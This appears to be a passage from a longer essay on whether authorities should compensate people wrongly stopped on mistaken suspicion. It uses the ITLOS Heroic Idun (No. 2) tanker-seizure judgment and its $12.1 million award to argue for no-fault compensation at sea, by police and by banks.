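The law of the sea compensates for mistakes more generously than most law on land. Under Article 110(3) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if a foreign navy boards a ship on one of the permitted grounds and its suspicions "prove to be unfounded", the ship must receive compensation for any loss, provided it did nothing to justify the suspicions. The ship doesn't have to show that the navy acted unreasonably.

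Article 106 covers seizing a ship on suspicion of piracy. It makes the seizing country liable to the flag state for any loss if it acted "without adequate grounds". A country that had adequate grounds but turned out to be wrong therefore owes nothing under this article, though the ship's owner might still claim for the boarding. Oddly, liability is stricter for boarding a ship than for seizing it, even though seizure is the graver step.

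### The *Heroic Idun*

Few courts have had to say what adequate grounds are. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) did so on 27 May 2026 in a case about an oil tanker. A navy had acted on another country's tip without checking it, as an official might act on a model's score, though no model was involved. The facts come from ITLOS's *The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case* (2026).

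The *Heroic Idun*, a 336-metre Marshall Islands-registered tanker with 26 people aboard, arrived off Nigeria on 7 August 2022 to load crude oil. It lacked the necessary papers, so it moved away to wait. The next evening a Nigerian naval vessel with its AIS switched off ordered the tanker to follow. According to the Marshall Islands, the crew feared the vessel was a pirate ship. The master headed out to sea, and the tanker raised a piracy alarm that proved false.

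On 10 August Nigerian officials sent WhatsApp messages to Equatorial Guinea, asking its navy to stop the tanker. They wrote that it had come to load crude without approval, was suspected of an illegal fuel supply operation and had raised a false alarm. Two days later an Equatoguinean warship found the tanker drifting in the exclusive economic zone of São Tomé and Príncipe, where that country controls fishing and other resources but foreign ships may sail freely. The warship's crew said they had "orders to shoot" if they saw anything suspicious, and made the tanker follow them to Equatorial Guinea.

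The authorities there held the ship and its crew for 92 days. They kept 15 of the men under guard ashore and questioned some of them without lawyers. In September the defence ministry fined the master about €2 million for crossing the country's economic zone without permission or a flag. The owners paid on 4 October, but the navy kept holding the tanker. On 10 November the Marshall Islands asked the tribunal to order the ship's prompt release. The next day Equatorial Guinea carried out an agreement to hand the ship over, and forced it to sail to Nigeria under escort.

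The request for prompt release was now useless, and the Marshall Islands dropped it. Nigeria released the tanker on 27 May 2023, after the owners had pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, paid a fine and restitution, and published an apology. It dropped all charges against the crew.

Equatorial Guinea defended the seizure as a measure against piracy. An officer told the tribunal that fuel theft and piracy in the Gulf of Guinea were "one and the same", because large ships supply pirates with stolen fuel. On this theory, the *Heroic Idun* might have been a pirates' mother ship.

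The ITLOS judges held that a navy needs less evidence to board a ship than to seize it. Seizure requires enough corroboration of the suspicion, though not conclusive proof. They then compared the messages from Nigeria with the legal definition of piracy. The main form of piracy is an act of violence, detention or plunder by a private ship against another ship, and the messages mentioned no such act. Loading oil without approval may be a crime, but neither that nor raising a false alarm is piracy.

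The judges also considered whether the tanker was a mother ship for pirates, because knowingly supplying pirates with fuel can count as piracy too. Pirates in the region mostly use fishing boats as mother ships. Equatorial Guinea cited five occasions since 2008 when pirates had hijacked very large tankers, but nobody suggested that they had hijacked this one. There was no evidence of pirate boats nearby, and Nigeria's navy had reported no attack in its waters for a year. The general link between stolen fuel and piracy was statistical, and the known facts about this ship did not support a connection to piracy.

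The judges also gave weight to what the navy had failed to do. It had about 60 hours between the request and the interception, and there is no evidence that anyone made an inquiry. The captain did not board the tanker to check his suspicions before diverting it. The judges did not make boarding first an absolute rule, but they said that it would be the proportionate course where circumstances permit. They concluded that Equatorial Guinea had lacked adequate grounds and had violated the freedom of navigation. They based the compensation on the general duty of countries to repair the harm that their unlawful acts cause:

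| Loss | Award |
|---|---|
| Income the ship would have earned | $5,900,000 |
| Harm to the 26 crew, at $1,750 each per day | $4,186,000 |
| Fuel | $939,335 |
| Repairs | $300,000 |
| Medical care and support for the crew | $276,297 |
| Extra pay for the crew | $265,973 |
| Sending the crew home and replacing them | $100,000 |
| Port fees, insurance and travel | $134,979 |
| Total | $12,102,584 |

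Equatorial Guinea must also repay the fine of €2,000,132. Reed Smith, a law firm that acted for the Marshall Islands, calls this the tribunal's highest award ever. Equatorial Guinea had argued that the crew should first have sued in its own courts. The judges disagreed, since the men were in the country only because its navy had brought them there.

The award includes no compensation for the crew's 197 days in Nigeria, more than two-thirds of their captivity. The judges found the forced transfer unlawful, but they were not satisfied that Equatorial Guinea had directly caused the losses that followed it, and Nigeria was not a party to the case. They also held that the convention contains no general duty to notify the flag state when a navy takes enforcement measures against a ship, which makes it harder to challenge those measures quickly.

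The two countries agreed in April 2023 to bring the case to the tribunal, and Maritime Review's *Landmark judgement against African State* reports that the hearings took place in October 2025. The judgment came three years and nine months after the seizure. The money goes to the Marshall Islands, not directly to the crew. This crew had an owner with good lawyers and a flag state willing to sue. The crew of a small fishing boat would be unlikely to have either, and a ship without nationality has no flag state to claim for it.

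### Whether authorities should pay for false positives

Most people who lose time or money to a mistaken forecast have to show that someone broke the law before they receive compensation. Article 110(3) suggests a different rule, under which an authority pays for a mistake even if it acted reasonably. The fairness argument is the same as for compensating people in quarantine, because the person who is the subject of the forecast bears a loss so that others can be safer.

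Compensation is also a test of whether an intervention is worthwhile. In the invented payment example, the correct holds gain £392,000 and the mistaken ones cost £199,800, half of which is trouble for customers. Paying each of the 9,990 wrongly held customers £10 would cost £99,900. The benefits would still be much larger than the costs, so those who gain from the scheme could afford to compensate those who lose. If an authority says it could never afford to pay the innocent people it stops, it may have underestimated the harm to them.

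Compensation at sea could be modest. The US Coast Guard found no contraband or apparent offence on 24 of the 212 boats it interdicted. Paying each of those crews $10,000 would have cost $240,000, or about $1,100 per interdiction. The United States has not joined the convention, but it could adopt such a rule itself.

One objection is that some of the compensation would go to criminals, such as smugglers who threw their cargo overboard before the ship was boarded. Article 110(3) answers much of this objection by compensating a ship only if it did nothing to justify the suspicion, but officials will be tempted to treat any unusual behaviour as a justification. They should have to show that the ship did something that would justify suspicion of the particular offence.

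Liability could also make officials too reluctant to act. A police force that pays compensation for its mistakes but earns nothing from the crimes it prevents has a reason to let suspects go. Paying compensation from a central government fund would remove that reason, but it would also remove the force's financial incentive to avoid mistakes. Publishing the payments for each force would restore some of the incentive. The problem is smaller for British banks, because they already lose money when they let a scam through.

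Paying without proof of fault should therefore be general practice where officials can find out that they were wrong and the loss is more than trivial. A bank should cover the ordinary losses that its late explanations cause, and a driver such as Alek Schott, whose car deputies searched without finding contraband, should receive a fixed sum without having to sue. A two-minute stop at a checkpoint doesn't need payment, because everyone shares the burden and processing the claims would cost more than the harm. Whoever pays should also correct the record, because the same error may otherwise lead to another stop.

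When officials detain someone to prevent a future crime, they can't find out whether that person would have committed it, so the government would have to pay everyone it detained, as with quarantine. Germany already pays most people who are acquitted after pre-trial detention, unless they brought the detention on themselves through serious fault. Its parliament raised the rate for non-financial harm from €25 to €75 a day in 2020. The judges in the *Heroic Idun* case awarded about twenty times as much for each day a crew member spent in detention.
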